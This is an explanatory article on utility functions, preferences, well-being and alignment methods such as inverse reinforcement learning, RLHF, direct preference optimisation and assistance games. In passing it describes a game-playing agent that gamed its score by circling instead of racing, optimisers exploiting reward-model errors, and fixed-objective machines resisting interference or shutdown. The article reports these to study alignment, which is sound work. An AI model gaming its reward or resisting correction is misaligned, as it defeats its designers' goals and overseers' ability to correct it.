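# Utility functions, human preferences and well-being in AI alignment

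## What is a utility function, and what does it say about a person?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Researchers need some statement of what that is, because a common way to build a capable system is to give it something to maximise. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a program tries out actions, receives numbers in return, and adjusts its behaviour to make their total as large as possible. If the numbers reward the wrong thing, the program learns the wrong behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls a program trained to score points in the racing game CoastRunners. It drove in circles, running up a high score without ever finishing the race. Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a technical part (how to get an artificial agent to follow a given set of values reliably) and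 a normative part (which values those should be).

Much of the field uses one mathematical object, the utility function, for both parts. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred options have higher expected values. Utility functions come from decision theory and economics, where their role was fairly modest.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason. Someone may prefer the bus to a taxi because it is cheaper, out of habit, or for the sake of the climate. When a person counts two options as equally good, decision theorists call this indifference.

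Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 0 and −8, as Schwarz notes in *Preference*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory. At the beginning of the twentieth century, the ordinalists, a group of economists around Vilfredo Pareto, held that such numbers can represent only a ranking. A choice of tea over coffee shows which the person ranks higher, but no choice of that kind could show that tea is worth twice as much to them.

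If the ordinalists were right, the numbers would be useless for choices that involve chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin flips, one between outcomes assigned the numbers 2 and 4, the other between outcomes assigned 0 and 5. The first flip has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But on their view the 5 only marks the top place in the ranking, and 10 would mark it just as well. Replacing the 5 with 10 gives the second flip the higher average, 5 against 3, without changing the person's ranking of the four outcomes.

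### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved this problem by proposing to ask people about gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. A lottery, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. They set four conditions, or axioms, on how a person ranks lotteries.

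The first is completeness. Given any two options, the person ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. The second is transitivity. If they rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they rank A at least as high as C. The third is continuity. If they rank B somewhere between A and C, they find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. The last is independence. If they rank A at least as high as B, they rank a gamble between A and some third option at least as high as the same gamble with B in place of A.

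An old argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can be led to lose money. If someone holds A but prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, they will swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A, which leaves them where they began with less money. Continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to be worth taking for $10. Many people deny this, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which also carries a small risk of death. Independence rests on the idea that a choice between two gambles should depend only on how they differ. Completeness has the weakest defence of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers think rationality doesn't require this. Whether real people satisfy the axioms is a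 separate and contested question.

What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the person always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L that leads to outcome O₁ with probability p₁, to O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

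(There is also a technical assumption, that the person treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.)

Suppose we want to find these numbers for a woman who is looking for work. We assign 0 to her worst outcome, a year of unemployment, and 1 to her best, a research post she has long wanted. She also has a firm offer from a school. We then ask whether she would give up the school job for a gamble that gives her the research post with some probability and the year of unemployment otherwise. She takes the gamble if the probability is 90%, keeps the school job if it is 50%, and is indifferent if it is 70%. At 70%, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and because she is indifferent, the school job also has a utility of 0.7. Suppose the same procedure gives a job in an insurance office a utility of 0.4.

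From these few answers, we can work out many choices she hasn't been asked about. A coin flip between the school job and unemployment has an expected utility of 0.35, so if her preferences satisfy the axioms, she should turn it down for the certain office job, which has a utility of 0.4. The scale also extends beyond its two end points. If she later hears of an even better post, and would be indifferent between the research post for certain and a coin flip between the new post and unemployment, the new post has a utility of 2.

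Schwarz describes the method as applying the rule of expected utility backwards. The rule is ordinarily used to work out what a person should choose from what they want, whereas this method starts with the person's choices and assigns numbers that summarise them. The woman does no sums, and 0.7 need not correspond to anything in her head. The axioms concern whether her preferences are consistent with one another and do not restrict what she may care about. Someone who thinks only of the salary, someone who takes the office job to stay near an ailing parent and someone bent on harming a neighbour can all have equally well-behaved utility functions.

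In the example, the woman's choices stood in for her preferences, but Schwarz warns that the two don't always match. Someone may take an apple over a banana because they wrongly believe the banana is made of wax. Someone who is indifferent still has to pick something, and the pick looks just like a preference. Being offered a choice can also change what a person believes about the options, and so how they rank them. On the economists' notion of revealed preference, which infers preferences from choices, completeness is almost guaranteed, because a person who must choose will choose. Completeness is a much stronger assumption when applied to what people actually judge to be better.

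### What the numbers leave open

The end points 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Replacing u with 100u + 20 changes no choices, because it multiplies every lottery's expected value by 100 and adds 20, which leaves the lotteries in the same order. Squaring the numbers keeps the certain outcomes in order but misrepresents the person's preference about the gamble.

| Option | u | 100u + 20 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
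| Year of unemployment | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Office job | 0.4 | 60 | 0.16 |
| School job | 0.7 | 90 | 0.49 |
| Research post | 1 | 120 | 1 |
| Coin flip: school job or unemployment (expected value) | 0.35 | 55 | 0.245 |

The coin flip ranks below the office job in the first two columns of numbers, as her preferences require, but above it in the last. More generally, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that any two functions that represent the same preferences through expected values differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant.

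Utility scales are usually compared to temperature scales. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68. Similarly, the research post has two and a half times the utility of the office job on the first scale (1 against 0.4) but twice the utility on the second (120 against 60), so neither ratio means anything. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from the office job to the school job is three quarters of the step from unemployment to the office job (0.3 against 0.4 on the first scale, 30 against 40 on the second).

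The lack of a fixed zero and unit matters most when comparing two people. Suppose an AI system can do a favour for either Ana or Ben, and the favour would raise Ana's utility by 0.3 or Ben's by 0.5. These numbers don't show that Ben would gain more, because Ana's preferences are just as well represented by numbers a hundred times larger, on which she gains 30. Nothing in either person's choices favours one scale over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who rank three cities identically and accept exactly the same gambles among them. For one, the options could range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other, from bad to quite bad. Adding utilities across people, or even comparing their gains, requires a further assumption that the theorem does not supply.

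### Two meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" is older than the theorem and used to mean something else. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, defined it in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* as the property by which an object "tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and treated all of these as the same thing. On his account, something is in a person's interest when it adds to the sum of their pleasures or reduces the sum of their pains. Economists later used "utility" for the good itself, and later still for the number that represents a preference, and both of these uses are still current.

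Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that this ambiguity has done real damage and that people should stop using "utility" to mean a person's good. Two inferences need care. The first is from "she prefers it" to "it is better for her". This inference may be right, but it needs a justification, either that a person's good consists in getting what they prefer or that people form their preferences by working out what is good for them. Neither might be true of the daughter who stays near her parent.

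The other mistake is to treat the size of the utility number as a measure of how much good an outcome does. This is harder to spot because it remains a mistake even if people always prefer what is better for them. In the earlier example, the school job had a utility of 0.7. Suppose we could measure directly how good each outcome would be for the woman, and the school job lay exactly halfway between unemployment and the research post. If she were neutral about risks to her own good, she would give up the job for a 50% chance of the post. But she is cautious and holds out for 70%. Another applicant, who is neutral about such risks but for whom the job really is seven tenths of the way up, would also hold out for 70%. The job has a utility of 0.7 for both applicants, and nobody could tell them apart from their choices between these gambles, because the number depends on both how good the job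 is for the person and how they feel about risk.

Treating the number as a measure of good therefore assumes that risk to a person's good is neither bad nor welcome in itself. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli's work of 1738. Broome finds it implausible on its face, because it makes one unit of benefit for certain exactly as good for a person as an even chance of two units or none. Kenneth Arrow had pointed out by 1951 that the squares of the numbers would describe the same behaviour equally well, as long as one took their square roots before averaging. The von Neumann–Morgenstern scale makes the rule simplest, but that gives it no special ethical standing. Arrow thought that treating it as if it did would let people's taste for gambling determine how a society should distribute its income.

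John Harsanyi, another economist, disagreed. He held that these utilities show how much subjective importance a person attaches to various goals, and so have a proper place in ethics. Broome replies that Harsanyi was relying on the name "utility" rather than its definition. But Broome also thinks Harsanyi's own work offers a much better argument, so the conclusion may be defensible even though it does not follow from the theorem.

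### Well-being

Using a separate term for a person's good avoids some of this trouble, and philosophers mostly use "well-being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is good for a person in itself, not as a means to something else. A salary is good for someone because of what it buys, so it isn't part of their well-being, though the enjoyment or security it brings might be. Well-being is also distinct from moral goodness. A gift to charity may be admirable and help others, but that leaves open whether it is good for the giver. The term also covers what is bad for a person, and a life of unending agony may be worse for someone than no life at all. So well-being seems to have a natural zero, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility lacks.

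There are three main theories of well-being. According to hedonism, well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, also called desire theory, it consists in getting what one prefers. According to the objective-list theory, several things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Bentham's concept of utility is hedonist. People who infer what is good for a person from their choices assume the preference-satisfaction theory, usually without saying so. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is compatible with all three theories.

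### Six things an AI could aim at

Gabriel distinguishes six possible goals for an AI system that serves a person, and orders them so that each is meant to fix a fault in the one before.

The AI could follow a person's *instructions* literally, but this can go badly, as it did for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Perhaps the AI should instead follow *expressed intentions* and do what the person means, which takes a great deal of knowledge of language and custom. But people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a system that works much faster than they do cannot keep stopping to ask.

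The AI could instead follow *revealed preferences*, the preferences a person shows through their behaviour. Data on these are plentiful, and economists have long experience with them. But people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and some want to control or hurt others. Deprived people may also have learned to ask for little. Behaviour is also a poor guide to situations that rarely come up, such as emergencies. The AI could avoid some of these problems by following *informed preferences*, meaning what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Nobody can observe those directly, though, so somebody has to correct the preferences that people do show. Gabriel, citing Hume, adds that a perfectly informed person could still want to harm themselves or someone else.

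Another option is for the AI to serve the person's *interests*, or well-being, by doing what is objectively best for them. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about this than one might expect, since most accept that health, shelter and relationships matter. But theft can be in a person's interest without being permissible, and a list of interests contains no rule for weighing one person's against another's. The last option is *values*, where the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. This raises the questions of which values to use and who has the right to choose them. Gabriel still favours this option. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to establish which moral theory is true.

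A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function fits most naturally with revealed preferences, since it summarizes choices. The mathematics is the same for informed preferences, but it is hard to find out what the person would choose if they were better informed. If the target is the person's interests, the designers need a theory of well-being before they can assign any numbers, and the three theories can imply quite different treatment of the same person.

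## How do alignment researchers learn a utility function from people?

The job-seeker's utilities came from asking her about gambles until she was indifferent. Nobody could ask a person enough of these questions to cover everything an AI system might do. Alignment researchers instead collect evidence that is easier to get, such as how people act or which of two answers they prefer, and fit a utility function to it.

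### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng developed around 2000, is a way to find a reward function that would explain a given behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each state and action, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of those numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, finding behaviour that scores well on a given reward function.

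People infer each other's goals from behaviour all the time. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell describes watching someone walk up to a cash machine, press some buttons and take the money. An onlooker sees a person getting cash and hardly notices the movements of the arms and legs. If the person steps back and does it again, the onlooker may suspect that they are trying to get round the withdrawal limit. If there were a camera nearby, the onlooker would probably think the person was acting in a film.

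To infer what people want from what they do, a machine needs a rule connecting the two. The simplest rule is that people always choose what they most prefer, but it fails when they make mistakes. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

Most researchers therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual form of this assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which borrows a formula from physics:

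P(c) ∝ exp(β·E[U(c)])

The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the job-seeker is choosing between the school job (utility 0.7) and the office job (0.4). If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 1, she takes the school job 57% of the time, and if β is 10, 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, the probability that she takes it approaches 100%.

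With this rule, a machine can use ordinary probability to learn from choices. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to value tea one unit above coffee or coffee one unit above tea. With β at 1, the owner would choose tea 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. After the owner chooses tea once, the robot should believe with 73% probability that they prefer tea. That probability should rise to 88% after two such choices and 95% after three. Real applications use the same reasoning for long sequences of actions and many possible reward functions.

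The formula also supplies a unit for utility, though a different one from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Their scale depends on which gambles a person accepts, while this one depends on how consistently the person chooses. Someone who picks tea 95% of the time gets a bigger utility gap than someone who picks it 60% of the time. This is a substantial assumption, because people can also choose consistently when little is at stake. A shopper may always take the cheaper of two identical tins, even if it saves only a few pence.

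Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, review several justifications for the Boltzmann rule, including that it describes a person who has to spend effort to find the best option. They also point out that people's errors are often systematic. For instance, people react to the wording of a choice and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Random noise doesn't capture such errors, so the fitted function may not be the right one.

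Inverse reinforcement learning is also limited in practice because someone has to demonstrate the behaviour, and a person can't easily show a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar body how to move.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked which clip they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their answers, while the robot or program learned to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly. The contractors then compared clips of the new behaviour. About an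 hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It turns comparisons into numbers with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total reward of clip A. The formula is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β set to 1. It equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so its value depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

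| Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) | How often raters should prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2.2 | 90% |
| 4.6 | 99% |

Researchers read the table from right to left, inferring the gap in scores from how often raters prefer A. If raters prefer A 73% of the time, the implied gap is about 1, and if they prefer it 90% of the time, about 2.2. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A reward model's scores, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

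In the formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. Real raters sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that each answer was random. They also discarded every pair that a rater could not compare. The reward model's training data therefore contained no incomparable pairs, whether or not the raters' own preferences satisfied the completeness axiom.

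OpenAI later applied the method to language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to help turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to a set of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
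2. For each of about 33,000 requests, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses from the model. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. A reward model learned to give each response a score, such that the gap between two scores matched the odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other.
3. The language model responded to new requests, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its behaviour after step one, because the reward model is imperfect and a system that optimises it too hard will exploit its errors.

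Contractors preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred responses from an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

### One score from raters who disagree

Suppose answer A beats answer B in 73% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A one point higher than B. This could happen because every rater mildly prefers A and would pick it about 73% of the time, or because 73% of raters strongly prefer A and always pick it, while the other 27% strongly prefer B and always pick that. Developers usually train the reward model on pooled ratings that don't identify the rater, so it learns the same gap in both cases. But an assistant that always gives answer A would suit everyone fairly well in the first case and fail more than a quarter of people in the second.

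Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, which would help most users slightly but badly harm the few who need the money.

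Some numbers make the problem clearer. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 units. The average user gains 3.2 units. But the answer with the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 below the answer without it. Each rating records which answer someone preferred and leaves out by how much. (Averaging the units also assumes a common scale for different people, which, as with Ana and Ben, their choices alone cannot provide.)

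Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average rate at which raters prefer it to the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins only 40% against A but all of them against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model would therefore put B on top, although most raters prefer A. Raters who understand the system have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority claimed to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

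One remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) takes a more direct approach and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for each user.

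### What the raters judge

Even raters who agree completely are answering a fairly narrow question. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had not written most of the requests they worked on, so they had to guess from the text what the user wanted. The researchers acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong. They also described InstructGPT as aligned with the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

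Early in the project, contractors also marked whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They replaced it with narrower questions that contractors could answer from the text, such as whether the response contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. When contractors compared responses for training, they prioritized helpfulness.

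A rater who compares two drafts of a resignation letter can tell which is clearer and more tactful, but doesn't know whether the writer should resign. From these ratings, the reward model learns to predict how good a response looks to a stranger who has just read it. The ratings were not designed to measure whether using the system makes people better off.

### What has changed since

In 2023, a simpler procedure made the separate reward model unnecessary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as RLHF: a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For any reward function, a formula gives the language model that achieves this goal best. They turned the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the language model:

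r(answer) = λ · log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model) + a constant

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and the constant is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on reward gaps. Suppose λ is 1, and the new model is twice as likely as the starting model to give answer A and half as likely to give answer B. The implied reward gap is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.4, which corresponds to raters preferring A 80% of the time. Training adjusts the language model directly until these implied percentages fit the ratings. The method removes the reinforcement learning and a lot of engineering, but it still assumes that a single reward function explains people's choices. It has become a standard choice for models with published weights, according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models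 Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

By 2026, human comparisons were only one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, developers often check answers automatically, against a known solution or by running the code. *PaperGym* (2026) describes these verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train models to reason. For tasks with no single right answer, many researchers use rubrics, which list criteria for a good response. Another AI model judges the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the judgements into one number. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubrics most useful where answers deserve partial credit or where the quality of an explanation matters. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes a drawback, which is that rubrics depend heavily on the AI judge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended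 Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports as signs that large-scale training now uses rubrics too. Constitutional AI is a related method in which a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles.

Training with verifiable rewards or rubrics still aims to maximize a single number, but that number comes from a different source. A passing test shows that the code works, so nobody has to compare two answers. Whoever writes a rubric's criteria and sets their weights decides how to weigh clarity against completeness. In RLHF, that trade-off was implicit in the raters' choices.

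### Russell's three principles and assistance games

Russell objects to something that most of these methods share. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine with a fixed objective will resist attempts to interfere. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles instead:

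1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" very broadly. Li (2021), in *Free Will and Machines*, quotes his book's definition of them as "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". In *If We Succeed*, Russell describes them more technically as preferences among lotteries, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, whose prizes are complete futures of the world. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues' contractors ranked clips lasting a second or two.

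Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reproduces a passage in which Russell proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer. In principle, there could be billions of separate models, one for each person on Earth. Russell avoids the word "values" because it suggests a moral code. He defines behaviour broadly to include requests, commands, inaction, and the artefacts and institutions that people have made.

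Under this definition, wanting to stay capable and independent is also a preference. Russell told 80,000 Hours that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents eventually do with a child. Philosophers may still doubt that preferences this broad amount to what is good for a person.

The assistance game is the formal version of Russell's proposal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The reward depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ, which represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with probabilities for its possible values and updates them as it watches the human, like the robot that learned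 about tea. In inverse reinforcement learning the human just does the task, but in an assistance game the human can also try to teach the robot, and the robot can take that into account. Neither needs a separate incentive, because teaching and learning both raise their shared reward.

Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose an assistant is about to book a holiday for its user, and it estimates an 80% chance that the trip is worth 1 unit to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the assistant lets her veto the booking, and she knows what she wants, she will veto a bad trip, so the expected value rises to 0.8. An assistant that was certain she wanted the trip would gain nothing by asking. Russell cites a similar general result, that a robot uncertain about human preferences has no incentive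 to stop people from switching it off. The argument weakens if the user often vetoes things she would have liked.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings, with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in a simplified version of Minecraft. The assistant helps a human build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 possible plans. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The researchers' own algorithm learned to predict the plan and the human's next actions, and used these predictions to look ahead. Working with a simulated human, it built about 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 200 to 158.

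Real players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. An expert human assistant received 4.0, and an AI that had learned by imitating the expert received 1.7. The experiment did not compare assistance games with full RLHF, because raters could hardly judge a single step left or right out of context.

The project also tested the Boltzmann assumption. The researchers needed a simulated human to train an assistant, and one candidate was a program that chose roughly according to the Boltzmann rule. It predicted real people's actions poorly, and it completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players completed 25%. Models that had learned from recordings of real players predicted far better, and the researchers chose one that combined such learning with some planning.

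Assistance games remain an active research topic. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, studies games in which the human and the robot take turns. Laidlaw and colleagues have sketched how to train chatbots through assistance games, where each message is a move and another language model judges whether the user's task got done. They expect a chatbot trained this way to ask more clarifying questions.

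### The preferentist approach

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these methods share a set of assumptions, which they call the preferentist approach to alignment. They divide it into four theses:

1. Human behaviour is well modelled as an approximate attempt to satisfy preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
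3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it acts to satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge all four theses. They describe the theses as a cluster of views, and most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF and direct preference optimisation all rely on the first, and Russell's first principle comes close to stating the third. Developers who pool ratings from many people act on something like the fourth, and unintentionally combine those people's preferences by Borda count.

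A researcher can use these tools without believing the theses. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the Bradley–Terry model as a convenient way to turn comparisons into a score that a computer can optimise, and explicitly does not claim that human values are a single number. But once developers train a system to maximise the fitted score, that score is its target, whatever they believe about human values.

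Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common such assumptions are. They started from four influential papers, including those of Christiano and Ouyang and their colleagues, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, removed those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and read 94. Of the papers they read, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences to represent values, and 9% based values on principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, 87% explicitly or implicitly used utility maximisation, and 91% did not specify whose values an AI should follow.

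These figures probably overstate how far preferences dominate alignment research as a whole. Three of the four starting papers trained systems by RLHF, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences and rewards. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising for that reason. The sample also ends before the recent growth in training with rubrics. Some judgements were difficult too. Two people read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is only modestly better than chance when most of the answers are "no". They agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles.

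## Do people have a utility function that could be found?

Every method in the last section fits a utility function to people's behaviour. This can fail because many utility functions fit the same behaviour, and the behaviour doesn't show which is right. It can also fail because the person has no utility function for any method to find.

### One pattern of behaviour, three explanations

Suppose a household robot has watched its owner, Clara, for so long that it can predict what she will do in any situation. She chooses tea over coffee, walking to work over driving, and reading in the evening over watching television. At least three explanations of what she wants fit everything the robot has seen.

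| Explanation | Reward for what Clara does | Reward for the alternative | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| No goals | 0 | 0 | Follows fixed habits |

All three predict that Clara will drink tea, walk and read, but they differ on what the robot should do for her. If she is rational, it should bring her tea. If she is anti-rational, tea is the worst thing it could bring. If she has no goals, it doesn't matter what the robot brings.

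The three explanations come from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper uses "planner" for whatever connects a person's reward function to their behaviour, including their good sense, biases and mistakes. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Clara's habits are therefore compatible with a passion for stamp collecting that she never acts on.

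The robot can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. Its loss is the difference between the most reward it could have obtained for Clara and the reward it does obtain. Whatever the robot does, some reward function compatible with all her behaviour makes this loss at least half the worst possible.

Some ambiguity about rewards, such as the choice of scale, is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear once a machine has seen someone act in enough different environments. But more observation doesn't help in Clara's case, because the robot can already predict everything she would do.

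The Boltzmann model has the same problem. Its probabilities depend on β multiplied by utility, so reversing the sign of both leaves them unchanged. A person with β = 10 and utility U behaves exactly like a person with β = −10 and utility −U, who nearly always picks the option that is worse by their own utility. Researchers assume that β is positive, and they are surely right, but they did not learn this from the data.

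### Why simpler explanations do not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not rule out "Clara hates tea and always takes what she hates", even though that explanation sounds contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

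Any explanation of Clara's behaviour has to reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The "rational" explanation in the table adds only two instructions to that shortest program: give a reward of 1 to whatever the program would do and 0 to anything else, then choose the action with the higher reward. It is therefore about as short as an explanation can be. The other two explanations also need only a few extra instructions.

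A realistic account of Clara would need far more detail. One known bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of each participant's social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would specify how strong this bias is in Clara for each kind of goods, along with hundreds of other biases. It would probably be longer than the three explanations in the table, so a robot that preferred short explanations would reject it. Even if the robot found the realistic account, one more instruction could reverse the signs of both planner and reward, giving an account of almost the same length in which Clara wants the opposite.

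Armstrong and Mindermann prove the point about reversed signs, assuming that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Without that assumption, someone could invent a language in which the true account is a single character. They only conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and they support this with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. Someone who divides Clara's behaviour into aims and errors therefore adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

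They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time makes little difference, because the contrived explanations run about as fast as the behaviour itself. Another suggestion is that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes all three explanations in the table, but it would allow the explanation that Clara has no goals on weekdays and is perfectly rational at weekends.

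### Assumptions about human error

People's guesses about each other's aims often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and compare the need for them to Hume's point that facts about what is the case don't settle what ought to be. Their result therefore does not rule out inverse reinforcement learning, as long as somebody supplies the assumptions.

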